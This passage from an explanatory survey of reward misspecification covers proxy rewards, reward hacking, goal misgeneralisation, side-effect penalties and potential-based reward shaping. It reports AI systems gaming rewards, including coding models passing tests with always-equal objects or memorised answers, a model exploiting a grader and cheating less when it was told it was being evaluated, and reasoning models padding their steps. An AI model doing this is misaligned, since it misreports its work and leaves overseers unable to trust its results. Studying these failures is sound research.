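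Two of the five failures depend on whose aims count as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as worse only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a threat. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks did more to prevent dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. For a patient who can easily afford the insulin, the health-based proxy may be closer to the true aim.

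Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between each proxy and the true reward over 30 runs of an agent. In most cases it was strongly positive, even where the agent ended up exploiting the proxy. The only negative correlation was for average speed on the highway with the ramp. A proxy can track the true aim well across ordinary behaviour but fail at the extreme, where training pushes the agent. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

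These agents were small by today's standards, but the same rise and fall appears when language models train on flawed tests. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. The pass rate on those tests climbed to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. In one example, the model was asked to sort a list, and at step 20 it did. At step 40, it instead returned an object that compares as equal to anything, apparently treating this as a solution. By step 140, the model wrote in its reasoning that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

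In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested finished models in eight settings they had built, where a model could score well by doing something unintended, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. They compared four pairs of models, with one model in each pair from before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and one from after. The later models exploited the settings more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may be due to greater competence, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

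By contrast, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found less reward hacking in stronger models, though it never disappeared. Coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, and the study measured reward hacking as the gap between visible and hidden results. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

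This contradicts Pan and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A weak model that makes a legitimate attempt but fails to get the features working together will also show a gap, so part of the improvement is just better programming. Other cases were clearly gaming the tests, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Giving the agents more time to search for a solution didn't close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

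Pan and colleagues also kept the reward fixed and changed only the agent. Released models differ in training as well as capability, and the best ones now rarely cheat in some tests, so greater capability doesn't have to bring more cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the safety company Gray Swan's tests of models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time.

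A model that rarely takes shortcuts in a test may take them more often elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into shortcuts, and it took one in 34% of runs. When one line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls these results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task.

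## Underspecified objectives and what optimisation does with the gaps

When an objective leaves something out, the agent has no reason to preserve it. If the missing thing takes up time, money or space that could be used to raise the score, the agent has a reason to reduce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the designer to King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch made no exception for food. They use a model to work out when such an omission does serious harm.

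### Unmentioned features in a world with limited resources

In the model, the designer cares about L features of the world, and more of each is better. The reward function depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each feature has a minimum value. The agent starts from the world as it is and keeps raising its reward for as long as it can.

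If the agent settles into a final state, every feature the reward leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower one of those features slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in the reward and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a system that chooses what people see in an online feed. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is the hardest to measure, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, which uses up the 100 exactly, and the agent raises both rewarded features together:

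| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value rises to 20, its maximum, and then falls while the reward keeps rising. In the last step, the agent gives up 2 points of diversity and well-being for 0.14 points of reward.

Whether optimisation helps at a given moment depends on what the paper calls sensitivity, which is the value of a small increase in a feature divided by the resources that increase uses. In this example, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, that is 0.5 for the rewarded features and 0.07 for the others, so moving resources to the rewarded ones does about seven times as much good as harm. When all four features are at 5, the sensitivities are equal. If the feed had started there, optimisation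 would have done harm from the first step.

The loss in this example is limited because pushing a feature below zero frees no resources. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns or rising costs tend to ensure. The second is that at least one feature the objective leaves out can fall far enough.

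Suppose instead that the four features share 100 units of resources and each is worth the natural logarithm of its share. An equal split is worth 12.9. Giving 49 units to each rewarded feature and 1 to each of the others is worth 7.8. If the rewarded features get 49.99 each and the others 0.01, the total is −1.4, and it falls without limit as the smaller shares approach zero. The same happens whichever features the designer leaves out.

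The theorem doesn't cover every omission. If a unit of resources is worth the same to the designer wherever it goes, moving it from an unmentioned feature to a rewarded one doesn't leave the designer worse off. The model also assumes that every feature takes up resources the agent could use elsewhere. An agent gains nothing by running down a feature that takes up none.

### Limiting the agent's impact and updating its reward

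One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive is to stop the agent from changing any unmentioned feature. If the reward correctly values the features it mentions, any gain in reward is a real gain, because nothing else has changed. But in the feed example the agent couldn't do anything, because the starting state already uses up the whole 100.

The designer could also replace the reward, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the agent might wreck an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain before the first check. The only safe choice with such an agent is to switch it off immediately, so the paper assumes an efficient agent, which lowers unmentioned features only when doing so increases the reward. The designer rewards the J features with the highest sensitivity, lets the agent run briefly, and then reassesses. If the agent changes the world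 slowly enough between checks, every round helps. In the feed example, the designer would stop the agent when all four features reached 5.

Together, the two remedies lead to the best possible state. In each round, the designer rewards only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent keeps the rest constant. The feed needs two rounds. The agent first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, and then does the same with well-being and engagement.

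These guarantees require the designer to know how sensitive every feature is, including well-being, which the designer left out because it was hard to measure. A rough idea may be enough to choose what to reward next, since that choice depends only on how the sensitivities rank. The guarantees also depend on the assumption that the agent doesn't interfere with the designer's ability to update its reward.

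### When leaving something out is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether raising a proxy reward could ever lower the true one. They imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who considers each clean room worth one point.

Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, and the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. Any change that raises the proxy raises it by at least one point, and the owner can lose at most one point in the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, raising the proxy can make the owner worse off. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but the owner values these at 1 and 2.

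The general definition compares two reward functions over a given set of policies. They are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. The functions are unhackable if they never disagree about which of two policies is better. A tie under either function doesn't count as a disagreement, so an unhackable proxy can still be underspecified. For example, if the proxy leaves out the kitchen, a cleaning robot can get the maximum reward without ever cleaning it.

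Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that omissions are acceptable if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. This rule is too permissive if "thing" means only a whole room. Suppose the attic is worth 3 points, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 1.5, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. The proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, 3 to 2, but the owner ranks them the other way, 3 to 3.5. The kitchen meets the rule because it is worth less than either of the other rooms, but leaving it out changes the ranking because it is worth more than the 1-point difference between them.

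Even the safe case depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. It can fail under a stochastic policy, which chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the earlier example, each room is worth one point and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, while another always cleans the bedroom and kitchen but skips the attic one time in a hundred. On average, the proxy gives the first robot 2 points and the second 1.99, while the owner would give them 2 and 2.99.

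Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives them all the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that involve no randomness. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof is to gradually change the true reward into another that reverses the order of two policies. The two must tie just before they swap places, and the reward function at that moment is the proxy. A stricter kind of proxy, which may turn differences into ties but must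 keep existing ties, doesn't always exist.

These theorems are about what could happen. As the paper notes, a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because training may never produce the policies on which the two rewards disagree. The definition also includes harmless disagreements. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, though training is very unlikely to find that policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a stronger conclusion, that optimisation will eventually do damage, but from stronger assumptions.

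### Ties and gaps in the training data

Leaving the kitchen out of the objective creates a tie between cleaning it and skipping it, but ties can also arise when nothing is missing, as with the two equally short corridors. In either case, something outside the objective, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, determines what the agent does.

Even when the objective is complete and has no ties, the training data may fit more than one goal, as they did for the agent that learned to follow the expert bot. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies the same ambiguity in predictive models. It calls a training process underspecified if the process could produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other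 data.

The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.6 with two and a half days. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard model the paper uses, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 6% in the second.

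The researchers also trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease also differed only in their random starting values. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

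Poor results on new data can also come from misleading patterns in the training data. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict cancer in its training data, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse, and retraining would tend to produce the same fault. An underspecified process produces different faults each time, so a designer can look for it by training several copies and comparing them on unusual cases.

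When the trained system is an agent, the same ambiguity can affect its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

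In another experiment, researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow line. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

An agent can also leave the situations it was trained in by becoming more skilled. In a small world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more, so its experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees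 never grew back after the agent had cut them all down.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how many unusual situations training needs. In its example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in one corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner fails only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. If such mazes make up 3% of training, and training stops once the mouse is within 5% of the best possible score, the mouse may never learn to look for the cheese. In two of the paper's three environments, ordinary training needed such mazes to make up about 10% of the total, and in the third about 1%, so the 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply generally.

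Their remedy is to choose training situations by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best score possible in that situation. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. The paper proves that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret also does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available situations. In the corner maze, the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the underlying mazes were unusual, while ordinary training failed at that level. In a harder environment with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

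The method needs a way to generate the unusual situations and a reward that is correct in them. A designer who never thought of lava, as in the best-known example of inverse reward design, might have neither. Even correct feedback isn't always enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that, if every training label is right, a model that predicts the correct label scores the same as one that predicts the label a human would give, because the two differ only in cases where the human would be wrong.

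### Penalising side effects

Designers can't list everything that an agent should leave alone, so some researchers penalise change itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that could walk round a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but forbid the omelette. They subtract a penalty from the task reward instead:

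$$r - \beta \, d(s; s')$$

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between the two states, and β (not the transmission rate above) sets how much that difference counts. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state.

Suppose a vase stands in the suitcase robot's short corridor, and everything else the robot does before it exits is reversible. Breaking the vase makes the half of all possible states with an intact vase unreachable, so d is 0.5. The robot would break it on its second action, so the discounted penalty is 0.45β if it is applied once. Going straight through earns 36.5 − 0.45β, while a detour of one extra action earns 32.8, so the robot takes the detour if β is above 8.1. If there is no other route, it breaks the vase and delivers the suitcase unless β is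 above 81, in which case it does nothing. With any β between 8.1 and 81, the robot avoids the vase when there is a detour and still delivers the suitcase when there isn't, even though the task reward doesn't include vases.

*RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a different kind of penalty, with no task reward to balance it, reduced task success to zero with every random seed.

Relative reachability replaced a simpler measure that depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, and so penalised one broken vase as heavily as a hundred. The newer measure increases with the damage, but each further vase adds less than the last. Without discounting, each broken vase halves the number of states still in reach, so d is 0.5 after one vase, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and the tenth vase adds only about 0.001.

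The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by other people. In one test environment, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

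*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason to put the vase back. It also measures change by how much an action alters the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. But undoing an effect is sometimes useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. With the step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door again does not reduce the penalty.

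Lindner and colleagues' main objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. An agent's movements may slightly alter the weather, which doesn't matter, but causing a hurricane would. When small actions have large and unpredictable effects, a penalty that treats these cases alike will either allow serious harm or stop the agent from acting. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either, for instance when driving on a motorway. They conclude that the penalty must still reflect some notion of which effects are good or bad, which the designer hoped to avoid specifying.

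The objection is less serious in a simple, orderly environment where doing nothing is safe. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a narrower penalty to train agents in separate skills. Each skill is meant to change certain variables, and the penalty applies to changes in any others, with weights adjusted for each variable's range. The designer doesn't have to specify which changes would be harmful, but the penalty covers only the variables in the agent's description of the world. If that description leaves out water on the floor, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

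## Overspecified objectives and the solutions they rule out

A designer who knows a good way to do a task may write that method into the objective. Knox gives an example in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid and should reach a goal as quickly as possible. The designer gives a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and -1 for any other step. This reward works, because an agent that avoids every penalty takes a shortest route. But the designer had to decide in advance which steps are right. Knox asks what happens if the goal moves, or if the designer misunderstood which steps lead to it.

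Both problems can arise even in a row of five cells. The goal is at the right-hand end, so the designer deducts a point for each move left and nothing for moves right. If someone then moves the goal to the left-hand end, a robot in the middle cell has to lose two points to reach it. The best policy is to push against the right-hand wall for ever, which loses none. Suppose instead that the goal stays at the right-hand end, but the designer mistakenly reverses the penalties only in the fourth cell, so that moving right from it loses a point and moving left loses nothing. The robot can then step between the third and fourth cells for ever without penalty, but it has to lose a point to reach the goal.

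Knox's alternative is to subtract one point for every step until the agent reaches the goal. The total reward is then minus the number of steps taken, wherever the goal is. This reward has more non-zero entries than the one that specifies the route, because moves in both directions now lose a point. That is another reason to doubt that overspecification should be defined by counting entries, as Rani and colleagues do.

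Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and two standard AI textbooks agree. One of them, by Sutton and Barto, adds that designers should put knowledge about good behaviour in the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of value. Designers often add hints about behaviour to the reward instead, which is called reward shaping. Knox and co-workers reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 used reward shaping, for example to keep the car near the centre of its lane. Of these 13, they studied eight in detail, and none explicitly separated the hints from the true reward or used a recognised way of making the hints safe.

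### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give hints safely. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a hint on top of the task reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the discounted hints add up to

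$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains each intermediate potential when it enters a state and loses the same discounted amount when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials remain. The first is the same for every policy that starts from the same state. If the last is zero, the hints change every policy's total reward by the same constant, so they can't change which policy is best, however bad the designer's guesses are.

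Suppose the suitcase robot's potentials rise by ten with each stage of the job and return to zero when it exits. With γ = 0.9, the four-step delivery looks like this:

| Action | Potential before | Potential after | Hint | Discounted hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Go to the desk | 10 | 20 | 8 | 7.20 |
| Put down | 20 | 30 | 7 | 5.67 |
| Exit | 30 | 0 | −30 | −21.87 |

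The hints are positive on the first three steps and negative on the last. Their discounted sum is zero, so delivery still earns 36.5. If the robot picks the suitcase up and puts it down again at the door, it gains 9 and then loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the loop that ruined the ten-point bonus now earns nothing.

In a task that never ends, the theorem holds only if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit, so that the last term shrinks to zero (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). In a task that ends, the usual rule is to give every end state a potential of zero. Without discounting, every policy must also reach an end state eventually. The potential may change during training, provided that each hint uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the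 agent reached it.

The rule about end states is easy to break. Suppose the potential is 50 whenever the robot is holding the suitcase and zero otherwise, but the designer forgets to reset it to zero when the robot exits. If the robot picks up the suitcase and leaves with it, the hints are 45 and then −5, for a discounted total of 40.5, which is more than the 36.5 it still earns for delivery. With the reset, the second hint is −50, and taking the suitcase earns nothing.

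Ng and colleagues also prove that this is the only form of hint that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Bahrpeyma warns against reading too much into this result. Other hints can be harmless in a particular environment, as the five-point bonus for picking up the suitcase was.

Knox's route-dictating reward is close to a safe one, which subtracts one point per step and uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential, with no discounting. In the row of cells, a step to the right then scores zero, a step to the left loses two points and a push against the wall loses one. Suppose the goal moves to the left-hand end and nobody updates the potential. Waiting at the right-hand wall still loses a point every step, so the robot's best policy is to walk to the new goal, though the outdated potential may slow its learning.

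A good potential makes learning much easier. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper, that the ideal potential of a state is the total reward an optimal policy would earn from there. A designer who knew these totals would hardly need to train an agent, but an estimate can help. In one of the original experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which each move went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The researchers estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. Bahrpeyma notes that for simple learners that keep a table of estimated values, such shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the table's starting values. Sutton and Barto recommend something very close to this.

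Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested how much bad hints matter. A vision language model compared pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm and judged which was closer to the goal. The researchers trained a scoring model on these judgments and used it to help agents learn tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. Adding the scores directly to the reward for success helped on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. When the researchers used the scores as a potential instead, agents learned faster on all five tasks than with the success reward alone.

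In a further test, on opening a door, the researchers deliberately made every judgment wrong. The agents did worse at first but still learned the task. On the button task, a detailed reward written by people led to worse final policies than the potential did. That reward used information about the task that the agent couldn't see.

The theorem describes which policies are best but doesn't guarantee that an agent will find one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. However, learning was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms, so the designer should have less tuning to do.

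### When a hint becomes a loop worth repeating

An ad hoc bonus has no such protection. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to a line of four places with the goal beyond the last. Each step costs one point, except the final step into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a three-point bonus for each ordinary step forward. A step forward now earns two points and a step back costs one, so each trip forward and back earns one point. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points, but without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough earns more. If the designer instead gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns two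 points but a step back costs four. Each trip forward and back then costs two points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

Language models have learned similar loops. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for a correct final answer and adding a second model's score for each step of its reasoning. The small model learned to add many short, empty steps, some only a word or an emoji, and solved fewer problems than a model rewarded for correct answers alone. In one example, an empty step earned as little as 0.12, but the whole solution earned 146.

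One remedy Gao and colleagues tested was to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores then cancel, as potentials do, so extra steps can't raise the total without limit. This made training more stable, but limiting the total doesn't guarantee, as the theorem does, that the best policy stays the same. Other corrections can create new loopholes. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training set-up that penalised answers with more steps, where the model eventually put all its reasoning into a single enormous step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping component gives a model something new to exploit.

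Rewarding a stage of the work can also go wrong when the agent doesn't repeat that stage, as with the Lego robot that flipped its red block. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), which reported this case, split stacking into reaching for the brick, grasping it and placing it on the other one, with partial rewards along the way. Stacking a block properly requires lifting it, so the reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. The robot raised that face by turning the block over instead of lifting it. The designer's added detail about how stacking usually happens made the wrong behaviour score best.

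Krakovna and colleagues would also require the red block to end up with its top face above its bottom face, and its bottom face lined up with the top of the blue block. These requirements are reasonable for Lego, because bricks fit together only one way up. For plain wooden cubes, the first requirement would rule out a good stack with the red cube upside down. Whether a requirement is needless depends on what the designer wants the stack for.

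### One plan or all of them

In some tasks, the reward must depend on which stage the agent has reached. The robot that was supposed to alternate between corridors to spare the carpet couldn't do so reliably until its state recorded which one it had used. A reward machine supplies this kind of memory. It is a diagram of a task's stages, with arrows for the events that lead from one stage to the next, and the agent's reward depends on which arrow it follows.

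It is hard to draw the diagram without overspecifying the task. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game in which an agent gathers materials to build a bridge. The agent can make a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed, or an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory. Earlier researchers had a planning program find one plan and built the reward machine from that. If the plan is "wood, grass, toolshed", an agent standing next to some grass gets no credit for picking it up first.

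A partial-order plan is less strict, since it requires the agent to have wood and grass before it uses the toolshed but lets it collect them in either order. It still rules out the iron bridge, even when iron is nearby and the grass is far away. Varricchione and colleagues therefore build the machine from every partial-order plan that reaches the goal. The agent may follow any of these plans and loses one point for each step until it finishes.

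They prove that an optimal policy under this machine does at least as well, from every starting state, as an optimal policy under a machine built from any single plan. This is because the permissive machine allows everything the single-plan machine allows. Their theorem also ranks any single partial-order plan above any fixed sequence, but the proof covers only sequences that fit the partial-order plan. A fixed sequence for the iron bridge could beat a flexible plan for the rope bridge if the iron is closer.

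A second theorem gives a condition under which following the permissive machine can be as fast as any other way of reaching the goal. The planning program's description of the world must be "adequate", meaning that some fastest route passes through the stages of one of the plans, in an order that plan allows. The machine lets the agent follow any of the plans, but the plans can only use what the designer described. If the description leaves out grass, for example, the machine can't include the rope bridge.

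The researchers tested the machines on three tasks, each with ten maps of 41 by 41 cells, and trained every agent for ten million steps. On all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine ended up with higher rewards than agents restricted to one plan typically did. On one map, where the agent had to collect either gold or a gem, the permissive agent took 60 steps, as did an agent whose only plan was to get the gem. An agent told to reach the gold by rope bridge took 63, and one told to use an iron bridge never finished. A designer who picked the gem plan would have done just as well on this map, but the permissive machine removes the need to choose a plan.

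The permissive agents took longer to learn on every task, especially the one with the most plans. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions in the planning program's description, so listing them all may be impractical for a large task.

### The case for deliberate detail

Some requirements about behaviour are part of what the designer wants, so the objective should include them. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot with a sensor that counted how many cells looked clean. The robot could raise the count by carrying dirt to a bin, but also by covering it with a rug or picking it up and never delivering it. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot delivered none of the four pieces of dirt. When Osei added penalties for covering and abandoning dirt, the new robot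 delivered two pieces and covered none.

The penalty probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement. The second robot also trained for longer, and half of what it learned from was demonstrations of proper cleaning, which the first robot never saw. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of the robot's memory during training, and its performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The bad behaviour also didn't disappear completely. Osei's figures show one penalty in the final run, and since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the run still carrying a piece of dirt.

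Safety requirements are often easier to state as limits than as penalties. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent in a game-like world to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They first gave each requirement a weighted penalty and tried seven weights for each penalty. One requirement alone was easy to meet. With two, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights gave a policy that met both and did well at reaching the goal. With three, none of the 343 combinations did.

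They proposed stating each requirement as a limit on how often something may happen. During training, the weight of a penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it complies. The designer chooses a meaningful limit, such as 1% of the time, and training finds the weight. The designer still has to choose the right limit, because an agent allowed to spend 1% of its time in a forbidden area has no incentive to spend less.

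Detail can also make an agent more predictable. When two corridors are equally good, people who work in the building may still want to know which one the robot will take. A penalty of a hundredth of a point for using the right-hand corridor is enough to make the robot take the left one. If someone later blocks the left corridor, the robot still delivers by the right. A penalty of 50 points would produce the same behaviour on an ordinary day, but with the left corridor blocked, delivery would earn 36.5 − 45, or −8.5, and the robot would do better to exit at once.

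Whether to include a detail depends on why the designer wants it. If it is only there to speed up learning, the designer should try a potential first, and can follow Knox's advice to keep the hints in a separate function and plot the true reward alongside the shaped one. Giving up the guarantee can be reasonable when training is expensive and a slightly worse policy would do little harm. If all end states have a potential of zero, a run that nearly reaches the goal gets no more credit in total than one that goes nowhere. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops that rule, and with it the guarantee, to make learning faster.

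If a detail protects something the designer cares about, the designer should state that thing in the objective where possible. "Use the left corridor" keeps the robot dry only while the water is on the right, whereas a penalty for stepping in water works wherever the water is. But the penalty only helps if the robot can detect water. If it can't, dictating the route may be the best option, and someone has to change the instruction when the water moves.

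Prescribing a single plan makes most sense when the designer knows the plan is good and the environment is unlikely to change. The same caution applies to rewards tuned to one learning algorithm, tests that reject correct code because it isn't written in the expected way, and requests with conditions the task doesn't need.

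## Which mistakes people make when they write objectives

Most designers write reward functions by trial and error. They try one, watch what the trained agent does, change some numbers and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The method catches obvious failures, but the designer may test the reward with only one algorithm and one set of settings.

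### When a reward suits only one algorithm

To see how much this matters, the researchers used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. A run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it also has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

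A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct function gives a point whenever the agent isn't hungry and none when it is.

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it does well only in the settings its designer happened to use. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of agents trained with reward r across a range of learning settings D, meaning algorithms, their adjustable parameters and environments. Then r₁ is overfitted to a narrower range D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

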